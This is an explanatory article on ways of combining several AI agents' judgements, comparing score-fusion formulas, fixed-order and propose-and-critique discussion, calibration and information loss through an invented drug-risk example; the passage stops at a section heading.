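# Combining the judgements of several AI agents: score fusion, fixed-order discussion and propose-and-critique discussion

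## What does it mean to combine the outputs of several AI agents?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, summarise a medical record or argue for a conclusion. An agent is such a model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes its own documents or tools. When several agents judge the same case, they often disagree, so their outputs must be combined into one judgement. A fixed formula can do this without any contact between the agents, or the agents can read and answer one another first.

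Official definitions of an agent are usually stricter than the one used in research on joint judgement. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents pursue goals with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that they do so with little to no human oversight. In research on joint judgement, *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024) treats agents as prompted instances of a language model that discuss a task. "Five agents" can therefore mean one model that a program calls five times. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and catalogued 151 designs, 81.5% of which used the same underlying model for every agent in a debate. Copies of one model tend to go wrong on the same cases in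 the same direction (correlated errors), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A specialist agent judges a case from the viewpoint of one field, or from evidence that the other agents lack. Papers use the word "expert" for both, but the difference matters because separate evidence adds facts about a patient, while an instruction to reason like a cardiologist may only change what the model attends to. In *BLUEmed* (2026), a system that looks for errors in clinical notes, two expert agents each retrieve their own documents, one from WebMD and the other from the Mayo Clinic. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond what they all share, no conversation between them can add anything. Discussion might still help then, but only as extra thinking time.

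One reason to ask several agents is that a single reader misses things. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. Even years after receiving it, a patient can suffer severe lung damage from the high oxygen levels that are routine under general anaesthesia, and the earlier treatment can be hard to find in the patient's record. Hospitals already deal with such risks through clinics in which specialists work with a coordinator, and Clegg and colleagues think that arrangement suits a team of agents. Using several agents can also help when they all have the same expertise, because a model's answer varies from one run to the next and combining several runs removes some of the noise.

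### The drug case

The running example is an invented case. A doctor is considering a new drug for a patient who has a heart condition and reduced kidney function and already takes several medicines. Three specialist agents estimate the probability that the drug will harm this patient. The heart agent has the heart tests, the kidney agent has the blood tests, and the pharmacy agent has the list of current medicines. They report 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80 respectively. Among comparable patients who took the drug, 15 in 100 came to harm, so the base rate is 0.15.

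The kidney agent's score equals the base rate, so its evidence seems to have made no difference. The heart agent found something mildly reassuring, and only the pharmacy agent reports a high risk. The patient's medication list may include a medicine that interacts dangerously with the new drug, or the list may be out of date and the patient stopped taking that medicine months ago. The three scores fit both explanations equally well.

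Besides a number, an agent can return an answer ("do not prescribe"), its reasons, and the evidence behind them, such as the line in the medicine list that prompted the warning. Methods of combining outputs differ mainly in how much of this material they pass on.

### Three families of methods

In **score fusion**, the agents don't communicate with each other. Each reports a score, and a formula such as the minimum, maximum or average combines the scores. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) used fusion as its simplest condition. Three agents with different roles in an outpatient clinic rated, from 1 to 9, how much patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime should count. A program then averaged the ratings without calling a model again. In two other conditions, the agents revised their ratings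 over three rounds after exchanging either scores alone or scores with justifications and objections.

In **fixed-order discussion**, the agents speak in a preset sequence, and each sees some or all of what came before. The heart agent might open with 0.10 and its reasons. The kidney agent reads that before it answers, and the pharmacy agent reads both. The agents pass along text, usually a position with an explanation. The final judgement can come from the last speaker, a separate judge, or a formula applied to every agent's closing position. ChatEval, a system in which models evaluate text, has a mode of this kind. As Motger and colleagues describe it, three agents speak in the same order every round, each sees the whole earlier conversation, and the system ends with a vote or an average. In a related design, the order isn't fixed. In *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered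 Multiagent System*, a manager agent picks each speaker and broadcasts what that speaker says to all the others.

In **propose-and-critique discussion**, one agent proposes a judgement with reasons and others look for faults in it. The agents exchange objections, replies and revisions. The pharmacy agent, for example, would have to defend its 0.80 if another agent asked whether the patient was still taking that medicine. *PRISMATIC* (Ling, Lu and Chen, 2026) describes a prescribing system built this way. One agent drafts a prescription, a safety agent and a second critic examine it, and an evaluation agent either accepts the draft or sends it back. The evaluation agent acts as an adjudicator, whereas no single agent decides in the argumentative condition of Boresta and colleagues.

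Real systems do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts agents as non-communicating only if no model call reads another agent's output and a fixed rule, not a model, produces the final answer. By that test, a system in which a judge model reads independent reports from three specialists is not score fusion, even though the specialists never see one another's reports. The most common form of multi-agent debate is also hard to classify. All the agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise simultaneously, so there is no speaking order. Motger and colleagues found simultaneous exchange in 47.0% of designs and sequential exchange in 42.4%. Whether agents in a simultaneous debate actually criticise one another's answers depends on their instructions.

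### Votes, averages and how systems actually finish

The form of the output limits the choice of formula. A system can take a majority vote on discrete answers, such as option B or "prescribe", but it can't average them. It can average scores, and it can also turn them into answers by applying a threshold. Whether it applies the threshold before or after combining the scores can change the decision. Suppose the doctor withholds any drug with a risk above 0.30. If each agent applies that threshold and then votes, two vote to prescribe and one votes to withhold, so the patient gets the drug. If the system averages the scores first, the result is 0.35, which is above the threshold, so the doctor withholds the drug.

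Motger and colleagues examined how 151 debate designs reach a final answer. Only 97 specified a rule, and these divide as follows.

| How the final answer is reached | Designs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45 | 46.4% |
| Consensus (discussion until all agree) | 20 | 20.6% |
| A judge weighs the arguments | 13 | 13.4% |
| Scoring (agents rate the candidate answers; the best total wins) | 10 | 10.3% |
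| Weighted vote | 5 | 5.2% |
| Average | 4 | 4.1% |

Judges are more common than the 13.4% suggests. Across all 151 designs, the agents decided collectively in 52.3% and a judge had the authority to decide in 39.1%. An earlier review, *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), also found that most systems end in a majority vote, a judge's decision or consensus. It defines consensus as nobody disagreeing with the proposed solution or, preferably, everyone explicitly agreeing.

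Four designs provide little evidence for the drug case, where the outputs are probabilities. The survey excluded systems with no discussion, so the 4.1% shows how rare averaging is only among systems that use discussion. Still, most of this research concerns general knowledge, mathematics and formal reasoning, where an answer is right or wrong and a vote is the natural way to finish. Its results need some care when applied to risk estimates.

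### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a team reports that its three agents did better after discussing the drug than one agent did alone. The discussion may have caused the improvement, but so may the additional model calls or any additional evidence the team used.

A comparison of discussion with averaging should use the same agents and evidence in both conditions. If the discussing pharmacy agent can look up interactions in a database, the pharmacy agent in the averaging condition needs that database too. If one agent could read all three files, the comparison should also include that agent working alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a set of puzzles among five copies of a small model. Debate between the copies reached 18.2% accuracy, while a single call to the same model with all the evidence reached 92.5%.

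Computing cost is the harder condition, because discussion is expensive in a way that a count of agents hides. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and an agent in a discussion has to read what the others wrote. Take *K* agents and *T* rounds, and suppose that after the opening round each agent reads the latest messages of all the others. Let *r* be the share of a single independent call's tokens that goes to the reply. The discussion then costs as much as

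*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K* (*K* − 1) *r*

independent answers. With three agents, two rounds and *r* = ½, that makes 6 + 3 = 9. The fair rival to a two-round discussion of the drug is thus an average of nine scores, three from each specialist. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five copies of a model debated for three rounds and used 19,571 tokens per question, as much as about 22 independent answers.

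Researchers can seldom give discussion and a baseline exactly equal resources, because money, time and tokens do not rise in proportion to one another. *PACE* has researchers declare, before seeing any results, which resources they will match. They can then claim that discussion helps only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of those resources, and they can reject the claim if a baseline that used no more than discussion did just as well.

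Whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), a single agent got 80.4% of questions right and a debate got 84.4%, averaged over 23 models and four kinds of question. A majority vote over nine independent answers, the same number the debate generated, got 84.8%, and the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses a different control, in which agents revise their own work alone for several rounds. One model reached 66.7% that way and 60.7% in debate.

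A team of agents can be compared with its average member or its best one. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, borrow two terms for this from research on human teams. A team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member, and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best one. They measure the shortfall as the best member's accuracy minus the team's, divided by the best member's accuracy, so a team at 72% whose best member scores 80% has a gap of 10%. Weak synergy is easy to achieve when one agent knows far more than the others. If the pharmacy agent is usually right about drug interactions, a team that beats the average of the three agents may still do worse than the pharmacy agent alone. The choice of best agent should rest on earlier patients, though, because it is easy to pick the right specialist once the outcome is known.

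### Log loss and calibration

Accuracy works for discrete answers, but a probability of 0.80 is neither right nor wrong when the patient comes to harm, so forecasts need a different measure. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a forecast *p* of harm, it is −ln *p* if harm follows and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero.

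If the drug harms the patient, the pharmacy agent's loss is 0.22, the kidney agent's 1.90 and the heart agent's 2.30. If the patient stays well, the heart agent has the lowest loss at 0.11, followed by the kidney agent at 0.16 and the pharmacy agent at 1.61. One patient is little evidence of how good an agent's predictions are, so researchers average the loss over many. They can compare that average with the loss of a forecaster who ignores the agents and always gives a 0.15 probability of harm. If 15% of patients are harmed, that forecaster's average loss is about 0.42, and any method with a higher average loss on the same patients is worse than ignoring the agents.

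Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system reports a 0.80 probability of harm for each of 100 patients and 80 of them come to harm, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 do, its forecasts were too high by 0.30. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels, weighting each level by how often the system uses it. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 15% of patients come to harm, a forecaster who always says 0.15 is perfectly calibrated but tells the doctor nothing about any particular patient.

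Debate can also worsen calibration without changing accuracy much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that, on hard multiple-choice exam questions, debate among copies of one small model was about as accurate as a vote using the same amount of compute. But all the agents agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Calibration error was 0.271 for debate and 0.079 for the independent answers.

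## What do the minimum, the maximum and the average each assume?

In the drug case, the heart, kidney and pharmacy agents put the probability of harm at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80. The joint estimate can range from 0.10 to 0.85, depending on the formula. Two of the rules use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the event.

| Rule | Calculation | Joint estimate |
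|---|---|---|
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.10 |
| Median | middle score | 0.15 |
| Average of log-odds | average the three log-odds, then convert back | 0.30 |
| Average | (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.35 |
| Corrected Bayesian pooling | start at the base rate and add each agent's evidence | 0.72 |
| Maximum | highest score | 0.80 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.20) | 0.85 |

At the doctor's threshold of 0.30, the patient would get the drug under the minimum, the median and the average of log-odds, but not under the other four rules. The average of log-odds is only just below the threshold, at 0.2997 before rounding.

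The right formula depends on what the scores represent. If the agents make noisy estimates of one risk from the same evidence, an average makes sense because some of the noise cancels. If they have separate evidence about one risk, the formula should add up that evidence, and the result can lie outside the range of their scores. If each agent watches for a different danger, one high score is enough to make the total risk high. The drug case doesn't fit any of these neatly because the specialists have separate evidence and watch for partly different dangers.

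### Any alarm counts, or all must agree

The maximum crosses a threshold when any one agent's score does, while the minimum crosses it only when every agent's score does. Which one is more cautious depends on what the score measures. If the agents had reported the probability that the drug is safe (0.90, 0.85 and 0.20), the minimum would be 0.20, which is equivalent to a maximum of 0.80 for harm.

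Suppose three detectors each raise the alarm in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. Under the maximum, a harmless case avoids a false alarm only if none of the three detectors raises one, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, but the system catches 99.9% of dangerous cases. Under the minimum, false alarms fall to 1 in 8,000 harmless cases, but detection falls to 0.9³ = 72.9%. The maximum therefore suits problems where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, and the minimum suits those where a false alarm does far more harm, for example because it triggers an irreversible step.

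A detector's silence is also evidence, so costs aren't the only consideration. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) applies this to software requirements proposed by several runs of language models, raising the odds that a requirement is valid for each run that lists it and lowering them for each run that omits it. For the three detectors, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a silence multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. At a base rate of 15%, the probability of danger is only 3.4% after one alarm and two silences but 86% after two alarms and one silence, yet the maximum raises the alarm in both cases.

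Low scores from the other detectors mean much less if those detectors could not have detected the danger. *SpecLook* (2026), a system that answers questions about images, takes the maximum over several views to decide whether an object is present. This is sensible because an object may be visible in only one view. Similarly, heart tests can't reveal a drug interaction, so the heart agent's 0.10 is weak evidence against the pharmacy agent's warning.

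If each score were the risk of a separate harm, the probability of at least one harm could not be below the maximum, 0.80. Noisy-OR gives the exact figure, 0.85, when the harms occur independently. Noisy-OR is the wrong rule when each agent reports the total risk. Three agents with no useful evidence would each report the base rate of 0.15, and noisy-OR would combine their scores into 0.39.

A single badly calibrated agent can control the minimum or the maximum. If the pharmacy agent never reports less than 0.40, the maximum never falls below 0.40, and a doctor who applies a threshold of 0.30 to it never prescribes the drug. If the heart agent never reports more than 0.10, the minimum never exceeds 0.10, and a doctor who applies the same threshold to it prescribes the drug to everyone. An average of three scores includes only a third of any one agent's error. Even when no agent is biased,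 the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. For three estimates of the same risk with independent, normally distributed errors, the maximum is too high by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations.

Combining ranks instead of scores removes differences in how agents use the scale. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-Agent System and Combinatorial Fusion*, trained five models, each on a different moral value, and fused their outputs. Averaging ranks gave slightly more overlap with human-written answers than averaging scores (0.169 against 0.159). However, they chose the best of 26 combinations for each prompt by comparing them with the human answer, which a working system would not have. Ranking also needs several candidates to compare, so it can't help with a single patient.

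Some systems combine the rules. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026), medical specialist agents answer multiple-choice questions, each with a confidence score. If all the specialists agree, the system reports the highest score. Otherwise it blends the mean and the minimum of the winning side's scores, giving the mean more weight when the majority is larger. If two of three specialists agree, with scores of 0.90 and 0.60, the system reports ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.70. Taking the maximum after full agreement is only safe if the specialists had a real chance of disagreeing.

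### Why averaging works

When one agent's estimate is too high and another's too low, their errors partly cancel in the average. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied this effect in groups of neural networks and called the disagreement among the members their ambiguity. If *y* is 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and *p̄* is the average of the scores *pᵢ*, then

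(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*pᵢ* − *y*)² − mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The average's squared error equals the agents' mean squared error minus the spread of their scores. If the drug harms the patient, the agents' squared errors are 0.81, 0.72 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.524. The spread is 0.102, so the average's squared error is 0.422. If the patient stays well, the agents' mean squared error is 0.224 and the average's is 0.122. The doctor can calculate the spread before knowing the outcome, and so knows in advance how much lower the average's squared error will be than the agents' mean.

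The average can still have a larger error than the best agent. In the case where harm occurs, the pharmacy agent's error of 0.04 is less than a tenth of the average's error. The identity also does not mean that more disagreement is always better, because adding noise to the scores would usually raise the individual errors as well as the spread.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used the decomposition to explain which models are worth adding to a team of forecasters. They tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions about world events. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked third on its own but made forecasts unlike the others'. Removing it and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing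 GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues work at a forecasting company. They picked the best team on the same questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more believable than the size of each contribution.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the agents' errors are. Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's error and *r* the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average of *n* agents is then

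*s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With independent errors (*r* = 0), the variance of the average is *s*²/*n*, so eight agents cut the variance to an eighth. With *r* = 0.5 it is 0.5625 *s*², and the eight agents are equivalent to only 1/0.5625, or about 1.8, independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives this effective number as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which can never exceed 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.5 even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Real panels are not far from this. The nine language-model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share, however many there are.

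### The jury theorem for votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classical result on majority voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability *p* above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With *p* = 0.7, three voters reach 78% and nine reach 90%. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. For example, when nine voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

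For the three detectors, a majority vote catches 97.2% of dangers with 0.7% false alarms, better than a single detector on both counts. Like the average, this result assumes that the detectors make independent errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if language models made independent errors, the best team would be the most accurate models. Because their errors are strongly correlated, the paper recommends choosing models partly for how much new information each adds.

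A vote among an odd number of agents gives the same decision as comparing the median score with the threshold. In the drug case, the vote would have the same result even if the pharmacy agent had reported 0.99.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

In statistics, an opinion pool is a formula that merges several probabilities into one. Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed the field in 1986, and two kinds of pool from that literature are still common. A linear pool averages the probabilities, with or without weights. A logarithmic pool averages their logarithms, converts the results back to ordinary numbers, and rescales them to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as averaging log-odds.

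Linear and logarithmic pools differ in how they handle new evidence that every agent accepts. Suppose a blood test triples the odds of harm. If the system pools the drug scores logarithmically, it gets 0.56 whether it applies the test result before or after pooling. If it pools them linearly, it gets 0.51 when it applies the result before pooling and 0.62 when it applies it afterwards. But a linear pool has an advantage when agents divide harm into several kinds, such as bleeding and kidney failure. The total risk is then the same whether the system adds up the kinds before or after pooling, whereas with a logarithmic pool the two totals can differ.

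*SpecLook* proves that, of all distributions, the equally weighted logarithmic pool has the smallest average divergence from the members' distributions, where divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Duplicating every member leaves the result unchanged. The pool is therefore safe to use with copies of one model, but agreement among independent agents can never make the system more confident than they are.

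A designer can restore that confidence by sharpening the pooled estimate. *JudgeMoE* (2026) merges the score distributions of several language-model judges. It divides the weighted average of the logarithms by 0.7 before rescaling, which strengthens whatever the judges agree on. The same adjustment would lower the drug estimate from 0.30 to 0.23. It pushes probabilities away from one half, so it lowers 0.30 as if that were reassuring, even though 0.30 is twice the base rate.

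### Adding up separate evidence

Corrected Bayesian pooling measures each score against the base rate instead. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, derive it from Bayes' theorem for programs that each see a different kind of data. Each agent's score already includes the base rate, or prior. Adding up the log-odds of *n* scores therefore counts the prior *n* times, and the correction subtracts it *n* − 1 times:

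pooled log-odds = sum of the agents' log-odds − (*n* − 1) × prior log-odds.

In the drug case the working is:

- heart agent: ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20
- kidney agent: ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73
- pharmacy agent: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39
- sum: −2.55 (from unrounded values)
- prior: ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, subtracted twice
- pooled log-odds: −2.55 + 3.47 = 0.92, a probability of 0.72

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds of harm are 0.176. The heart agent's evidence multiplies them by 0.63, the kidney agent's leaves them unchanged and the pharmacy agent's multiplies them by 22.7, giving odds of 2.52. So the kidney agent's score has no effect, whereas in an average it pulls the result down. Without the correction, the formula would return a probability of 0.07, below all three scores.

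The calculation needs the scores to be calibrated and based on the same prior. It also needs conditional independence, meaning that once the outcome is known, one agent's evidence must not help predict another's. Among patients who come to harm, those with worrying heart tests must be no more likely than the rest to have worrying blood tests, and the same must hold among patients who stay well. This is doubtful here because heart disease and kidney disease often occur together.

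Treating shared evidence as independent can cause a large error. If two agents read the same medicine list and each reported 0.80, corrected pooling would count the list twice and return 0.99, while an average would stay at 0.80. The formula can't detect the overlap because the scores don't record which evidence each agent used.

For calibrated and conditionally independent judgements, the derivation by Kittler and colleagues adds the agents' evidence without dividing it by the number of agents. Averaging the log-odds does divide it, yet the average is sometimes called the Bayesian answer, and Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that some researchers advocate it as the standard under the same assumptions. In the drug case, one method gives 0.30 and the other 0.72.

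### The classic comparison

Kittler and colleagues derive the other common rules from the same starting point. If every score is close to the prior, multiplying the evidence gives nearly the same result as adding each agent's departure from the prior to the prior itself, which they call the sum rule. In the drug case it gives 0.15 − 0.05 + 0 + 0.65 = 0.75, close to the exact 0.72. But it is only an approximation, and with a second agent at 0.80 in place of the heart agent it would give an impossible 1.45. When all answers are equally likely beforehand, the sum rule picks the same answer as a plain average. The minimum, maximum and median are further approximations or substitutes, and majority voting follows if each agent rounds its scores to a single choice.

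They then tested the rules on two problems. The first was checking the identity of 37 people from a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. They measured the error rate for this problem at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The second was reading 2,213 handwritten digits with four different programs.

| Rule | Identity check: error rate | Digits read correctly |
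|---|---|---|
| Best single program | 1.4% | 94.77% |
| Sum | 0.7% | 98.05% |
| Median | 1.2% | 98.19% |
| Majority vote | not tested | 97.96% |
| Product | 1.4% | 84.69% |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 86.00% |
| Maximum | 12.2% | 93.93% |

The sum rule did best or nearly best, although it rests on the strongest assumptions. The product and the minimum were less accurate on digits than any single program, because one program could rule out the correct digit by giving it a probability of zero. The maximum's 12.2% error rate in the identity test was the same as that of the frontal photograph, the weakest of the three checks, and its 93.93% accuracy on digits was the same as that of one digit reader. That reader gave a probability of 1.00 in 16 of the 20 examples that Kittler and colleagues list, so its overconfidence probably determined the maximum's result.

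They attribute the sum rule's success to its tolerance of errors in the scores. In a product, an error matters relative to the score it affects, so a small error in a score near zero has a huge effect. In a sum, the same error is small compared with the total. If the heart agent had reported 0.01 instead of 0.10, the result of corrected pooling would fall from 0.72 to 0.19, while the average would fall only from 0.35 to 0.32. Corrected pooling is the better rule for accurate scores, but it needs agents that can tell 1% from 10%. Keeping scores away from zero partly fixes this, and *JudgeMoE* does so by adding a small constant to each probability before taking its logarithm.

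### What fusion has done for language models

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the median, using forecasts from twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 31 questions from a live tournament. They measured its Brier score, which is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The median scored 0.20, close to the 0.19 of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. The models' individual scores averaged 0.23, so the median beat the typical model, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. The models also shared a lean towards "yes" that no average or median of the raw forecasts could have removed. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 45% of the events happened.

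In *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, AAMAS 2026), three models estimated a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price from photographs, with 100 images for each task. The median of the three guesses was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses, and it was reliably more accurate than the mean. On the two weight tasks, asking each model 75 times per image with varying amounts of randomness brought no significant gain over asking once, as the correlation formula would predict if a model repeats its own mistakes.

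The median's advantage may not carry over to probabilities. A guess of $2,000 for a $20 product ruins a mean of three guesses, but a probability can never be off by more than 1. Douven asked 15 models about 94 events that were settled after their training data ended, and the mean did better than the median, with a Brier score of 0.313 against 0.343, though both scores are worse than answering 50% every time would give.

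Douven then trained a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions to weight the 15 forecasts, and it scored 0.241. Nine of the models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the joint estimate. The size of a model's weight tended to increase with the independence of its errors and was almost unrelated to its accuracy. A score of 0.241 is barely better than 0.25, and some of the gain over the mean may come simply from avoiding extreme probabilities. A formula that used only two of the models scored 0.243, and it can't produce a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73.

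Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for learned weights in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They formed 1,121 pairs of models, with both models in each pair weaker than the best model in their comparison group, and measured how often the pair's combined forecast matched or beat that best model. A plain average did so for 6.2% of pairs, an average of log-odds for 4.6%, and a weighted sum of the probabilities, with weights fitted to separate training questions, for 28.1%. The weighted sum also did at least as well as both of its own members in 96% of pairs, against 66% for the plain average. Combining more than three models brought no further gain. The data were split randomly into training and test sets, so closely related questions could appear in both, which may overstate the benefit of the fitted weights.

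*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) tests a system trained to vary each agent's weight with the question, since an agent may be more reliable on some cases than on others. The medical, physics and computer-science experts were all Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with different role prompts. On multiple-choice questions from the three fields, the varying weights and fixed weights both reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for noisy-OR and 62.6% for a randomly chosen expert. Another version of the system, which also took the question into account, had the best calibration of the fusion methods but 64.8% accuracy. Sending each question to the expert in its field, without fusion, gave 67.2%. Results varied by several points between trials, so none of the gaps among the better methods is reliable.

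## What is lost when an agent's output is reduced to one number?

Score fusion can lose information when each agent turns its evidence into a score, and again when a formula combines the scores into one number. A better formula can reduce the second loss, but no formula can recover evidence that an agent left out of its score.

In the drug case, suppose the pharmacy agent reports 0.80 because the list of current medicines includes one that interacts dangerously with the new drug. The heart agent's file includes notes from a recent cardiology appointment. In one version of the patient's history, these notes record that the patient stopped taking the interacting medicine last month. In the other version, the notes have no such entry and the patient still takes it. The heart agent has no information about the interaction, so the entry doesn't affect its estimate, and it reports 0.10 in both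 versions. The kidney and pharmacy agents don't have access to the notes, so they also report the same scores in both versions, 0.15 and 0.80.

Each formula therefore gives the same output for both histories, whether that is 0.35 (the average), 0.72 (corrected Bayesian pooling) or 0.80 (the maximum). But 0.72 is a reasonable estimate only if the patient still takes the medicine. If the patient has stopped, the pharmacy agent's warning no longer applies, and the base rate and the mildly reassuring heart tests give 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, the doctor should withhold the drug in the first case and prescribe it in the second. A single line from the heart agent's notes would show whether the patient has stopped.

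### From a list of scores to one statistic

An average of 0.35 can come from scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80, or from three agents that all report 0.35. In the first case, a doctor would want to check the medicine list. In the second, no agent stands out, but if the three have separate evidence, each has found something that raises the risk well above the base rate of 0.15, and corrected pooling would give a joint estimate of 0.83. Taking the maximum also loses information, since a maximum of 0.80 is the same whether the other two agents report 0.10 or 0.79. A system can easily avoid this loss by storing the separate scores and showing them beside the joint estimate.

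A vote discards more information than an average does. Watanabe and Sun (2026) point out in *Empirical Cumulative Distribution Function Clustering for LLM-based Agent System Analysis* that a majority vote among 2*n* + 1 answers gives the same result whether all are right or only *n* + 1 are. They put reading-comprehension questions to GPT-4o mini ten times each, under many different personas and levels of randomness, and measured how close each response came to the correct answer. Sets of responses that gave equally accurate final answers often differed greatly in quality, especially when accuracy was low. However, they measured accuracy on only three questions at a time, so sets with equal scores were only loosely matched in accuracy.

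Agents that pass on decisions instead of probabilities can also stop learning from each other. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who take turns to speak about a yes-or-no question. In one example, Alice's first piece of evidence raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70, and Bob's lowers it to 0.55. Alice's second piece, whose meaning depends on Bob's, lowers it to 0.45. If Bob announces 0.55, Alice can work out what he saw and switch to "no", the more likely answer given all the evidence. If Bob announces only "yes", Alice learns nothing, because he would have said "yes" with either possible piece of evidence. With these numbers, agents that exchange only answers settle on the less likely answer in a quarter of cases.

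### Measuring what the scores leave out

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, put a number on the loss between evidence and score. Let *Y* be the outcome, *S* the information all agents share, *U* their private evidence, and *P*\* the scores they would report if each worked out its probability perfectly. *R*\* is the lowest average log loss that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, in addition to *S*. The reporting loss is

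Δ = *R*\*(*P*\*) − *R*\*(*U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*\*).

The last term is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much more someone who already knew the shared information and all the scores would learn about the outcome from the private evidence. If it is zero, the scores are sufficient and the private evidence would add nothing. Because the formula assumes perfect scores, any loss comes from reducing the evidence to scores, not from the agents' mistakes. The term is in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.

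Suppose that in the drug case, half the patients with these three scores have stopped the interacting medicine. The best forecast from the scores alone is 0.41, halfway between 0.10 and 0.72, and its average log loss is 0.68. Someone who could also read the heart agent's notes would forecast 0.10 or 0.72, depending on the patient's history, with an average loss of 0.46. The reporting loss for these patients is therefore about 0.22 nats.

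Reducing each agent's output to one number can lose all the information needed to answer the question. In Chu and Shen's simplest example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. Both types are equally likely, so whatever each agent has seen, it correctly reports a 50% probability that the delivery matches the order. Together the agents know the answer for certain, but their scores contain no information about it, and the reporting loss is ln 2 (0.693 nats).

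Announcing the scores again doesn't help. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) describes the same problem with two coins. Alice and Bob each toss one privately and must estimate the probability that the results differ. Both announce 50%, so they agree at once and have nothing to revise. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. They prove that it can't happen among perfectly rational agents with the same prior if the agents' private evidence is independent once the outcome is known. If such agents keep exchanging probabilities and come to agree, they have pooled everything they know.

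*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for substitutes, where one agent's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. With complements, it is worth more. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that knowing one of the coins doesn't reduce the expected squared error of 0.25, while knowing both reduces it to zero. The entry in the heart agent's notes is a complement to the medicine list because it matters only to someone who knows that the medicine is dangerous.

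### Testing the theory on language models

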